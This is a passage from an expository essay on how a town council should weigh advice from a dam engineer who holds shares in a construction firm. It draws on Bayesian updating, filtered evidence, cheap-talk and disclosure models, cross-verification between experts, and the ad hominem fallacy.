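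### Four failed tests out of ten

So far the engineer has given only a conclusion or a figure. If she supports it with test results, the council has to consider how she chose which results to show. Filtered evidence is true evidence selected by someone with a reason to show only part of it.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) shows that the same true statement can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. His example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the odds become 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else,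 the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16.

For the dam, suppose that a pressure test fails with probability 0.6 if the dam is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe, and that the results are otherwise independent. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each pass has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The engineer shows the council four failed tests. Starting from a credence of 0.2, the council should reach very different conclusions depending on what it knows about the testing:

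| How the engineer produced the four failures | Likelihood ratio | Council's credence |
|---|---|---|
| She ran four tests and all failed | 16 | 0.80 |
| She ran either four tests or ten, with equal probability, and shows every failure | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| She kept testing until four had failed | 1 | 0.20 |
| She ran ten tests and shows every failure | 0.56 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the six hidden passes outweigh the four failures. Ten tests would produce six failures on average at an unsafe dam and three at a safe one, so four failures are slight evidence that the dam is safe, though five would suggest that it is unsafe.

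The second row shows that uncertainty about hidden tests can make the four failures almost worthless as evidence, even when the council thinks it no more likely that she ran ten tests than that she ran four. If the dam is safe, four failures in ten tests are about 25 times as likely as four in four, so filtering is by far the easier way to produce such a report.

Four failures out of ten can lower the council's credence below 0.2, but a bare "replace" cannot, because it does not show how good a case the engineer could make. When she presents all her failed tests, the council can compare them with what she would probably have found at an unsafe dam. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that credence should rise with each new point a one-sided speaker makes, then drop when the speaker stops, because the listener now knows that there are no more points to come.

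Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. A listener who already knows the evidence on the other side has no reason to suspect that more is hidden. If the council has the complete test log, it can count all ten results, and the engineer's motive for stressing four of them makes no difference.

### Estimating the bias

The engineer's record is the most direct evidence of her bias, but it is hard to use. Goldman points out that a claim only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A forecast that a dam will fail is different, because if the council replaces the dam, nobody will find out whether the old one would have failed. The engineer's record can therefore show when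 she wrongly called a dam safe, but it will reveal her false alarms only where a town ignored her warning.

The council can learn something about her bias from how often she says "replace", even without knowing which dams were unsafe. If one dam in five is unsafe, an unbiased engineer condemns 26 per cent of them, and one with a 0.5 chance of saying "replace" regardless of the dam's condition condemns 63 per cent. Suppose she condemned 5 of the 20 dams she inspected before buying the shares and 12 of the 20 she inspected afterwards. Condemning 5 is about what an unbiased engineer would do, while condemning 12 suggests a probability of about 0.46 that she says "replace" regardless. With only 20 inspections, that probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.70. Some of the increase may also be because the later dams were in worse condition.

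Her standing among other engineers may be a poorer guide. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each could see how accurate the others' past predictions had been. When the scientists partly adopted the views of colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts than when they relied only on their own evidence. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few people.

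If the council has no record to go on, it can look at the circumstances. Philosophers of science have identified three conditions present in nearly all notorious cases of distorted research, including work on smoking and climate change: the findings were ambiguous or needed a lot of interpretation, some people had a strong incentive to influence them, and those people had the opportunity to do so. Research done under all three conditions may still be excellent, but it deserves more suspicion than research that lacks one of them.

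The conditions separate cases that a general distrust of industry would treat alike. A company testing a new battery has good reason to get the answer right, because customers will notice if the battery doesn't work. It has much less reason to be careful when it studies whether the battery causes a slow and subtle illness. A government department that checks its own disposal of nuclear waste may meet all three conditions without making any profit.

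The engineer's inspection also meets all three conditions, because it takes a lot of judgement, she owns the shares, and she decides where to test. If the council had someone else choose the test sites, she would have less chance to influence the result. The council might then lower its guess from 0.5 to 0.25, which would raise the likelihood ratio of "replace" from 1.7 to 2.8. These numbers can't be worked out from the conditions or from the size of her holding.

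### When nobody knows the numbers

A councillor could fairly object that figures such as 0.5 are guesses. Even trained assessors find it hard to judge bias. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* describes a test in which assessors compared pairs of medical trials, each pairing the trials that a statistical model had rated the most and least biased in a group. The assessors judged the two equally biased in 68 per cent of pairs. When they chose one as more biased, their choice matched the model's rating 79 per cent of the time for problems with blinding, but only 56 per cent of the time for missing results, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The model may also have been wrong about some of the trials.

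The council has to estimate the probability that she says "replace" regardless, even if only implicitly. If it ignores the shares, it treats that probability as 0, and if it throws away the report, it treats it as 1. Both are more extreme than almost any estimate it would make deliberately. It also has some basis for an estimate, since, as Goldman notes, an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out.

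For a single report of "replace", the council needs only its average guess of the chance that the engineer is biased, provided that her honesty is unrelated to the dam's condition. Suppose the council thinks she is equally likely to be completely honest or certain to say "replace" whatever she finds. The probability that she says "replace" is then 0.95 if the dam is unsafe and 0.55 if it is safe, the same as when she had a 0.5 chance of bias on this dam. With a numerical report, such as the seepage figure, the spread of the council's guesses also matters, because it determines how much weight the report gets.

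The council can also work backwards from its decision to find how biased the engineer would have to be before it should ignore her advice. Suppose a new dam costs £10 million and removes the risk of failure, and a failure would cost £25 million. Replacement is then worth the money when the probability of failure is above 10/25, or 0.4. The break-even level of bias is the one at which her advice to replace the dam would leave the council's credence in failure at exactly 0.4.

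| Cost of a failure | Replace if credence is above | Break-even probability that she says "replace" regardless |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 0.10 | None: replace whatever her bias |
| £45 million | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| £25 million | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If a failure would cost £100 million, the council should replace the dam even if the engineer's report is worthless, because the council's starting credence of 0.2 is already above the threshold. At £45 million, her record is enough to justify replacement, because the whole plausible range for her bias, 0.17 to 0.70, is below the break-even value of 0.85. At £25 million, the break-even value drops into that range, so the decision depends on how biased she is. The best estimate of 0.46 favours keeping the old dam, but better information about either the engineer or the dam could reverse that.

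The council also has an interest, because it would rather not spend £10 million. If it estimates the engineer's bias only after she has recommended replacement, it may be tempted to choose a figure high enough to justify doing nothing. It can guard against this by agreeing on a range for her bias before she reports.

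## Advisers who expect to be discounted

The corrections so far assume that the engineer's bias is fixed, so the council can estimate and remove it. That is reasonable if she is sincerely mistaken, because knowing that the council will discount her figures won't change how she reads the evidence. But if she shades her figures on purpose, she can adjust them in response to the discount.

Suppose she wants the council to think that the seepage is 10 litres a minute higher than it is. The true figure is 120, so she reports 130, but the council subtracts 10 and gets 120. Next time she reports 140, so that subtracting 10 leaves 130. If the council starts subtracting 20, she reports 150. No fixed discount works once she knows what it is, because she can raise her report enough to leave the council's estimate 10 litres a minute too high.

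### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information cheap talk can carry between people who want different things. They looked for equilibria, in which neither the sender nor the recipient could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

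Their standard example fits the dam if the dam's condition is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (as new) to 1 (worn out) and the council chooses its spending on the same scale. The council wants spending to match the condition, and its loss is the square of the gap between them. The engineer knows the condition exactly but wants spending to exceed it by an amount *b*. Her loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the level she wants. If *b* is 0.1 and the dam's condition is 0.5, she wants the council to spend 0.6, which is more than the town needs but less than the maximum of 1.

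She cannot credibly give exact figures, because if the council believed every number, she would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. But she may be able to say truthfully whether the condition is below or above some cut-off *x*. If she says "below", the council's best choice is the middle of that range, *x*/2. If she says "above", it is (1 + *x*)/2.

For this to be an equilibrium, she must be indifferent between the two messages when the condition is exactly *x*. If she preferred "above" at that point, she would also say "above" about dams slightly below it, and the cut-off would not hold. The spending she wants there is *x* + *b*, and because her losses are squared, she is indifferent when that amount lies halfway between the council's two choices:

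*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

*x* = ½ − 2*b*

When *b* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The council spends 0.15 if it hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it hears "above 0.3". For a dam at 0.25, the engineer would like the council to spend 0.35. The truthful message leads it to spend 0.15, which is 0.20 too low for her, and the false one leads it to spend 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. She tells the truth because the vague messages don't let her exaggerate only slightly.

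A third message would not be possible. The same indifference condition applies at every cut-off, so each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* at 0.1, three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which adds up to more than the whole scale. In general, *n* messages are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1.

| Extra spending the engineer wants (*b*) | Most messages possible | Share of the council's average loss that remains after her advice |
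|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

When *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero. The engineer would then say "above" about every dam, so her message conveys no information, although she knows the dam's condition perfectly.

This hurts the engineer too. With *b* at 0.1, her average loss is about four times what it would be if she could commit to reporting the exact truth. She therefore has a reason to want her advice to be checkable, even though she would exaggerate whenever it was not.

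Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium in their model divides the scale into ranges like this. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.) There is also always an equilibrium in which the expert conveys no information. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008), a survey of this research, explains that a decision-maker who expects only noise from an expert will get only noise. If the council has already decided to ignore the engineer, she gains nothing by making her report reflect the dam's condition.

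The figure of 0.25 applies to a single message. Valsecchi describes later work by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which a conversation with several rounds conveys more, provided the conflict is not too extreme. An engineer who wants as much spending as possible, whatever the dam's condition, is worse than any in the table, because she would always send whichever message led to the most spending. Similarly, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk (2024), if every gain for the adviser is an equal loss for the listener, the listener does no better with the advice than without it.

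### Evidence that the council can check

The engineer can easily exaggerate her overall opinion. She would find it harder to fake a core sample or a laboratory certificate, but she could still withhold one. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled this situation with a salesman on commission, who always wants to sell more. The salesman can report or conceal any fact about his product but cannot misstate one, because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids it. He could convey nothing through claims the buyer couldn't check, but Milgrom proved that with checkable facts he ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

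Suppose a laboratory grades wear on the dam from 1 (sound) to 5 (failing), with all five grades equally likely. The engineer has the certificate showing the grade, and the council knows she has it. She wants as much spending as possible.

If the grade is a 5, the engineer shows it. If she stayed silent with every other grade, the council would take silence to mean the average of 1 to 4, which is 2.5, so she would do better to show a 3 or a 4. But once she shows those, silence means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so she should show a 2 as well. Silence then reveals a grade of 1. Economists call this process unravelling. The council takes silence as evidence against the engineer's case, which here is good news for the town.

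Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. The buyer's opinion is therefore never lower than the full facts would justify. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves cannot be too optimistic on average, so an opinion that is never too low must always be right. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

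The proof assumes that the salesman cannot lie, that reporting costs him nothing, and that the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. The last assumption is often the weakest. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineer never sent a sample to the laboratory, and that she cannot prove she has no certificate. She may now be silent because she has nothing to report, so the council's best estimate after silence is about 2.6. An engineer with a 1 or a 2 gets a better estimate by staying silent, and unravelling stops at grade 3. The council faced the same difficulty when it saw four failed pressure tests without knowing whether there had been six others. It could avoid the problem by ordering the laboratory test itself, because it would then know that a certificate existed.

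In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has more facts than the buyer can take in, so he reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each fact the salesman left out is no better than the worst one he reported. If the engineer has twelve cores and the council will look at only four, the council should expect the four wettest and assume that the other eight are no wetter than the driest of those. The council misses some information, but it isn't misled if it reasons correctly.

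Many real listeners do not discount advice enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory experiments in which one person could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and tended to withhold unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, which suggests that they hid bad news because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

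If the council takes silence to mean average wear, a 3, the engineer can safely hide a 1 or a 2. The council would learn to do better with feedback, but a town that replaces one dam in a lifetime gets very little. It would be safer for the council to write down in advance which results the engineer must hand over and what it will assume about any that are missing.

Kartik (2009) observes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that most theory had assumed either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie without penalty ("cheap talk"). Most written advice falls between these two models. An engineer can put a false figure in a signed report, but she risks her licence if somebody drills in the same place and finds that it was wrong.

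### A second adviser with a stake

The council may not be able to find a second engineer who has nothing to gain. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) models a decision-maker who consults two experts, one after the other, who both have an interest in the decision. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Neither arrangement reveals everything the experts know in a single round, but a longer debate between opposed experts, with a chance for rebuttal, can.

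It makes sense that opposition helps. If one engineer wants more spending than the town needs and the other wants less, any exaggeration that benefits one harms the other, who has a reason to expose it.

The result about shared biases depends on whether the experts report in turn or simultaneously. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, point out that perfectly informed experts who report simultaneously can reveal everything in equilibrium, and that in the squared-loss example this holds even if their biases are similar. Suppose two engineers both want to spend 0.1 more than the town needs, and the council announces that it will act on the lower of their two figures. If the dam's condition is 0.5 and one engineer reports 0.5, the other has no reason to lie, because the council would ignore a report of 0.6, and a report of 0.4 would only reduce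 spending.

The rule fails if the engineers speak in turn, because the first can say 0.6 and the second, who also wants 0.6, will agree. They could also settle on 0.6 beforehand. A council that has to rely on two advisers with the same stake should therefore take their reports separately, before either has seen the other's.

Atakan and colleagues call this kind of comparison cross-verification. In their model, two experts with the same preferences choose what to investigate and then report privately to the decision-maker. If they run the same experiment and see the same result, any disagreement between their reports means that someone lied. The decision-maker cannot tell who lied, so to deter lying they need a response that both experts would dislike whatever the true result was. In one of the paper's examples, the experts' result moves the decision-maker's credence from 0.45 to either 0.3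 or 0.6. If the reports conflict, the decision-maker settles on 0.4 and takes an action that leaves the experts worse off than truthful reports would have, whichever result they saw.

Atakan and colleagues proved that such a punishment always exists if the experts have chosen the experiment that suits them best. Their main result is that the experts do as well as if they could have promised in advance to be honest. The experts report truthfully, but on an investigation they designed to serve their own interests. In some situations, the decision-maker can also gain in another equilibrium. If the council chose the test itself, it could not assume that a suitable punishment would exist.

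Cross-verification works best when both engineers have examined the same thing. If they drilled in different places, they may honestly disagree, so a conflict between them doesn't prove that either is lying. But the council learns little more about the rest of the dam from two reports on the same core than from one. It has to decide whether it is more worried about dishonesty or about gaps in the evidence.

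### Questions on which the adviser has no stake

An engineer who would exaggerate about one part of a job may have no reason to exaggerate about another. Marco Battaglini used this idea in 2002 to show that when a decision has more than one dimension, two perfectly informed experts can reveal everything they know, however strong their biases. Valsecchi summarises the result.

Suppose the council must decide how much to spend on the embankment and on the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam. One engineer owns shares in a firm that builds embankments, and another in a firm that makes spillway gates. The council can ask the first about the spillway and the second about the embankment. Neither gains by lying about that part, so the council can learn the truth about both.

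The method also works in less clear-cut cases. If an engineer profits from total spending but does not care how the town divides it, the council can still ask her about the division, but it needs someone with a different stake to advise on the total.

The council must know exactly what each engineer wants, and the parts of the decision must be separate. If the town has a fixed budget, money saved on the spillway may go to the embankment, so the embankment shareholder has a reason to say the spillway is fine.

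According to Valsecchi, Battaglini found in a later paper (2004) that full revelation is impossible if experts' observations contain independent errors, however many experts there are and however many dimensions the decision has. When both engineers' measurements are imperfect, the council would like to average their views of the embankment. But if it gives any weight to the embankment shareholder's view, she has a reason to exaggerate.

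Adding advisers can even leave the decision-maker worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when advisers must spend money or effort to disclose checkable evidence. Each adviser expects the others' information to bring the decision-maker closer to that adviser's own view anyway, and so has less reason to disclose. When hiding or falsifying evidence costs money instead, the same expectation can lead advisers to reveal more. The council should therefore pay for the drilling and laboratory work itself, so that neither engineer leaves it to the other.

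### When the biased adviser is the one to ask

Advice is useful only if it might change the decision. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a biased adviser can therefore be more useful than a neutral one. Someone who already favours an option may learn most from an adviser who favours it too, because a recommendation against the option from that adviser would be strong evidence against it.

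As before, the council starts with a credence of 0.2 that the dam is unsafe, and a new dam costs £10 million. If a failure would cost £400 million, the council should replace the dam unless its credence falls below 10/400, or 0.025. Each engineer will say only "replace" or "leave it", and the shareholder again says "replace" for the doubtful-looking dams that the neutral engineer would pass.

If the neutral engineer says "leave it", the credence drops to 0.027. That is still just above the threshold, so the council replaces the dam whatever she says, and her advice is worthless. If the shareholder says "leave it", the credence drops to about 0.007 and the council keeps the dam. The shareholder would say this about 56 per cent of the time. After allowing for the small risk that she is wrong, consulting her saves the town about £4 million on average.

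The ranking reverses if a failure would cost less, say £20 million. The council should then replace the dam only if its credence is above 0.5. Advice to replace the dam raises that credence to 0.69 if it comes from the neutral engineer, but only to 0.45 if it comes from the shareholder, so the council would keep the dam whatever the shareholder said. A council that leans towards keeping the dam might learn more from an engineer who usually opposes replacement.

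The shareholder's advice is useful in the £400 million case because her high standard for passing a dam matches what the town needs. She also has no reason to change her advice when the council allows for her shares, provided that she would not want a clean dam replaced. If she would condemn any dam for the money, her advice is useless. Her advantage also depends on the engineers giving one-word answers. If the neutral engineer could report "clean", "doubtful" or "bad", the council would learn everything the shareholder could tell it and more. The council should ask the neutral engineer for a fuller answer before it seeks out a biased adviser.

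### Choosing opponents and judging motives

Finding advisers with opposed interests can be difficult. The council might pair the shareholder with an engineer from a company that repairs old dams. They would disagree about whether to replace the dam or repair it, but both would profit if the council believed it was unsafe, so the council could not rely on their agreement that it was. A better opponent would be someone who loses money if the town spends anything, such as an engineer hired by a group of local taxpayers. The council could then show each engineer the other's report and ask for a reply, since the chance of rebuttal helped in Krishna and Morgan's model. This takes time and money, and Valsecchi notes that the research on multiple experts largely ignores both.

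These models also assume that the engineer calculates her advantage perfectly and that the council knows how much extra spending she wants. If the council is wrong about that, it can overspend. For example, if it thinks *b* is 0.1 but the true value is 0.2, the engineer's cut-off is 0.1 instead of 0.3. When she says "above", the council spends 0.65, although 0.55 would be right.

It is also a mistake to treat a sincere engineer as a strategist. Suppose she honestly overestimates wear by 0.1 every time and reports 0.57. Subtracting her usual error gives 0.47, which is exactly right. A council applying Crawford and Sobel's model would take the same report to mean only "above 0.3" and spend 0.65. The council can seldom be sure whether an engineer is sincere or strategic. This is another reason to ask for the cores, which a second engineer can examine in either case.

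## Doubting the adviser and rejecting the theory

A councillor who hears about the engineer's shares may want to do more than discount her report. He may say that she makes money if the council thinks the dam is unsafe, so it is probably fine. His argument has three steps:

1. The engineer profits if the council believes that the dam is unsafe.
2. So she is unreliable about whether the dam is unsafe.
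3. So the dam is safe.

The first step is true, and the second is roughly right but overstated. A stake makes bias more likely, but most of the Swiss dentists who could have earned money from an unnecessary filling did not recommend one. The council can fairly conclude that her advice to replace is weaker evidence than the same advice from an engineer without shares.

The third step doesn't follow, however unreliable she is. If she would condemn any dam, her report should leave the council exactly as confident in this one as it was before. The report would be evidence that the dam is safe only if she condemned safe dams more often than unsafe ones, and her shares give her no reason to do that.

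Suppose a group of taxpayers hires its own engineer and promises him a bonus if the town spends nothing, and he reports that the dam is safe. By the councillor's reasoning, the bonus shows that the dam is unsafe. Combined with the councillor's original argument, this would prove the dam both safe and unsafe without anyone inspecting it.

### Undercutting and rebutting reasons

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reason that the councillor has mixed up. A rebutting reason is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting reason is a reason to think a piece of evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true.

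Pollock's usual example is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer rely on its appearance, because a white object would look red too. The lamp's presence is an undercutting reason, and the object may well be red anyway. If the person who painted the object says that it is white, that is a rebutting reason.

The engineer's shares are an undercutting reason, like the lamp. A rebutting reason would have to come from evidence about the dam itself, such as fresh cores of sound concrete or ten years of gauge readings that show no movement.

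An undercutting reason moves the likelihood ratio of a report the council already has towards 1, while a rebutting reason adds new evidence with its own ratio below 1. In the table, the odds that the dam is unsafe start at 1 to 4, and a second engineer with the same skill and no stake may also inspect it. The two engineers' mistakes are unrelated.

| What the council knows | Odds that the dam is unsafe | Credence |
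|---|---|---|
| An engineer with no stake says "replace" | 1/4 × 9 | 0.69 |
| The engineer would have said "replace" about any dam | 1/4 × 1 | 0.20 |
| She has no stake, but the second engineer says "leave it" | 1/4 × 9 × 1/9 | 0.20 |
| She would have said "replace" about any dam, and the second engineer says "leave it" | 1/4 × 1 × 1/9 | 0.03 |

In this case, cancelling her report and outweighing it happen to give the same credence, 0.20. Only the second engineer's evidence can lower it further.

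If the council sets the report aside, it still has everything else it knows. The 0.20 figure came from experience with similar dams, which the engineer's shares do not affect. If the dam keeper had also photographed new cracks, the photographs would count for as much as before.

Some discoveries both undercut an adviser's evidence and rebut her conclusion. The council learned that the engineer had shown it only the four failures out of ten pressure tests. Her selection made those failures weaker evidence that the dam was unsafe, and the six passes she had hidden were evidence that it was safe.

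### Three layers of the engineer's advice

The councillor also doesn't make clear what he is rejecting. Suppose the dam is an earth embankment with a concrete wall through its centre to hold back the water. In the report, the engineer makes a general claim about concrete, applies it to this wall, and recommends a new dam.

| Claim | What supports it | How her shares could distort it |
|---|---|---|
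| **Theory:** concrete made with certain kinds of stone swells and cracks over the years if it stays wet | Decades of laboratory work and experience with other structures | Hardly at all |
| **Application:** this wall contains such stone and will crack through within ten years | Her cores, her measurements and her judgement | Through where she drills, how she reads the cores and what she reports |
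| **Recommendation:** the town should build a new dam | The application, plus the costs and risks of each alternative | Directly, because her shares gain only if the town rebuilds |

Silica in some kinds of stone does react with alkalis in cement, forming a gel that swells as it absorbs water. Thomas Stanton, an engineer in California's highway department, described the problem in 1940, and researchers in many countries have studied it since. The advising engineer did not produce their evidence and could not change it.

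The same doubt about the engineer therefore lowers the council's credence in the theory much less than its credence that this dam is unsafe. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.95 in the theory from its reading. If the engineer had no stake and her word again had a likelihood ratio of 9, her agreement would raise that credence to 0.99. If the council then learned that her word was worthless, its credence in the theory would return to 0.95, a drop of 4 percentage points. Its credence that this dam is unsafe would fall from 0.69 to 0.20, a drop of 49 points.

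Financial interests can also influence a general theory when an industry pays for much of the research in a field. Coca-Cola, for example, funded some research on obesity. To check for this kind of influence, the council would need to ask who had funded the research on concrete, and it could learn very little about that from one engineer's shareholding.

The recommendation can be wrong even if everything else in the report is correct. The town might be able to drain the reservoir, lower the water level or reinforce the wall, none of which would raise the value of her shares. The recommendation can also be right when her diagnosis is wrong. If a failure would cost £100 million, a new dam is worth the money even at a credence of 0.20 in her diagnosis.

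A councillor who doubts an engineer's advice that the town needs a new dam may have a good point. But if he also denies that wet concrete swells, he is extending his doubt about the engineer to a subject where nobody was relying on her advice.

### Testimony and argument

Some of what the engineer writes is testimony, which the council can accept only by trusting her, and the rest is argument, which it can check. Suppose she reports that each metre of the wall is lengthening by 0.1 millimetres a year. The council has to trust her for that figure, but it can work out for itself that at that rate the 50-metre wall will grow by 50 millimetres in ten years, which is more than the 30 millimetres the joints have room for.

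Anybody on the council can multiply 0.1 by 50 by 10, and the adviser's shares cannot make the answer wrong. But she measured the 0.1 herself, so the conclusion is only as reliable as her report of that number.

If the council had her complete evidence and could follow every step, it would have no further use for her opinion. The condition of the dam affects the cores and the gauges, and these affect what she believes. Her opinion is useful mainly as a clue to evidence that the council has not seen. In probability theory, the argument is then said to "screen off" the person who gives it:

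P(unsafe | full argument, who gave it) = P(unsafe | full argument)

The vertical bar means "given". Once the council has the full argument, learning who gave it doesn't change the probability. The council then has no reason to trust her conclusion less because of her shares or more because of her thirty years of experience.

Councils can seldom judge an expert's argument without trusting the expert. A councillor who finds a calculation impressive but can't follow it is still trusting the engineer. A reader who sees only the argument also wouldn't know about contrary evidence that it leaves out, though a good expert would.

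Facts that only one side can supply cause trouble in ordinary disputes as well. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, the philosopher John Woods (2007) imagines a foreigner arguing with Gerda about whether the Netherlands' policy on assisted suicide is defensible. Many of the facts in Gerda's argument are new to the foreigner, who has only her word for them. Her reliability as an informant therefore still matters, even though the two are exchanging arguments.

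The council could mark every premise in the report that it accepts only on the engineer's word. If there are only a few, it may be able to pay someone else to check them, including the 0.1, without commissioning a whole new report.

### Attacks on the source

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. A claim's origin matters while nothing else supports it, and a daydream is poor evidence about molecules. But chemists have since confirmed the ring in other ways, so its origin no longer matters.

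An *ad hominem* argument is directed at the person who makes a claim. The abusive kind attacks the person's character, and the circumstantial kind points to something about their situation, such as a financial interest or party membership. "She owns shares in the construction firm" is a typical circumstantial ad hominem.

Textbooks usually list ad hominem arguments as fallacies, but Woods, drawing on work by David Hitchcock, traces that view back only to the mid-nineteenth century. For John Locke, an ad hominem meant pressing people with the consequences of their own principles or concessions, which can be a good way to argue.

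Woods divides the modern version into stages that resemble the councillor's argument. Someone points out a fact about an opponent, concludes that the opponent's case is in doubt, and may then conclude that there is reason to think the opponent's position is false. Woods defends the doubt as long as it is provisional, but he calls it "a blatant mistake" to conclude that a position must be false because its defender is biased.

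Bias can weaken a case even if every statement in it is true. A good case needs reasons that outweigh those on the other side, and Woods points out that biased people may give their own evidence too much weight or fail to take in the opposing evidence. The engineer could describe four wet cores accurately and never seriously consider what eight dry ones meant.

Woods also observes that people who make such a remark usually carry on with the discussion, and that the remark raises the standard the other person's case must meet. The council could sensibly respond to the engineer's shares in this way, by telling her that because of them it wants the full test log and an outside measurement of the wall. Just asking her whether the shares have influenced her would achieve much less. Woods finds it remarkable how readily people accept reassurance from someone whose judgement they have just questioned.

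Douglas Walton, who wrote many papers on fallacies with Woods before their views diverged, also defended some attacks of this kind. According to Woods, Walton treated them as ways to raise questions about a source's consistency, honesty, sincerity, reliability, moral character and judgement. It is better to put the attack as a question because the answer may be reassuring. If the council learns that the engineer sold her shares before the inspection, it can drop the matter.

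Woods goes further and denies that the ad hominem is a fallacy. He reserves that word for common and tempting mistakes, and he thinks people hardly ever treat an attack on a person as proof that the person's claim is false. He cites the "empirical record" but counts no cases. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, people rated a claim lower on average when they learned that it came from an unreliable source. The drop may have been reasonable, but it could also mean that some of them made the mistake Woods considers rare.

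### What experiments show about sources and arguments

In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) tested whether people weigh an argument and its source together in the way Bayes' rule requires. Good evidence should count for more when it comes from a reliable source, so the two factors should multiply rather than add.

In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations. In one, Dave says that a drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. He cites either one experiment or fifty, which he read about either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Dave's listener should be, and gave higher ratings for the better source and for the larger number of experiments, with especially high ratings when the two were combined.

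The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. Researchers asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after they read an argument from a consumer watchdog or from a junk email. An argument based on endorsements by sports stars changed their minds more if it came from the watchdog. The source made no statistically significant difference for the strongest argument, which listed ingredients and test results.

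This is not a clear case of the argument screening off its source, because the test results were themselves testimony. The email was the students' only evidence that the drink improved athletes' endurance by 7 per cent, so perhaps the source should have mattered more to them. With only 20 people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. It compared generally reliable and unreliable sources and did not isolate the effect of a financial stake.

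Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested how attacks on a person affect belief in that person's claims. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory, treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of discussion. According to Bhatai and Oaksford, this theory implies that an attack which breaks the rules should leave people's belief in the conclusion unchanged. The theory could not explain the changes in belief they measured. People were very sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim. Bhatai and Oaksford doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

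People who can tell when an adviser's interest is relevant may still discount the advice by the wrong amount. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A councillor may agree that the shares have no bearing on a multiplication he has checked himself, and still feel less sure of the answer.

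### When a weak case counts against the claim

Arguing badly for a claim does not make it less likely to be true. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky repeats the novelist Robert Pirsig's remark that the greatest fool in the world may say the sun is shining without making it dark outside. Yudkowsky's own example is flying-saucer cults, which would be evidence against aliens only if such cults were less likely to appear in a world with aliens than in one without them.

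A reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, argues that it is useful to know why people say what they say. Its example is two Mormon archaeologists. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, as Mormon tradition holds, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but the second deserves more attention because nobody has an obvious motive to believe it. If a reader then learned of a Mormon group whose scripture also taught the Zulu claim, the archaeologist's paper would lose that advantage. As with the engineer's "replace", learning of the motive can remove the support the paper gave the claim, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before the paper.

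A comment under the reply gives a reason to lower confidence in the theory even further. If many people have had strong reasons to look for evidence and have found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist.

Suppose the construction firm has spent five years and £2 million trying to show that the dam is unsafe. By now, it would have a 0.9 chance of having found a strong-looking case if the dam were unsafe, and a 0.3 chance if it were safe. But it brings the council only a few photographs of damp grass. A case this weak has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1 to 7, so the council's credence that the dam is unsafe should fall from 0.20 to 0.03.

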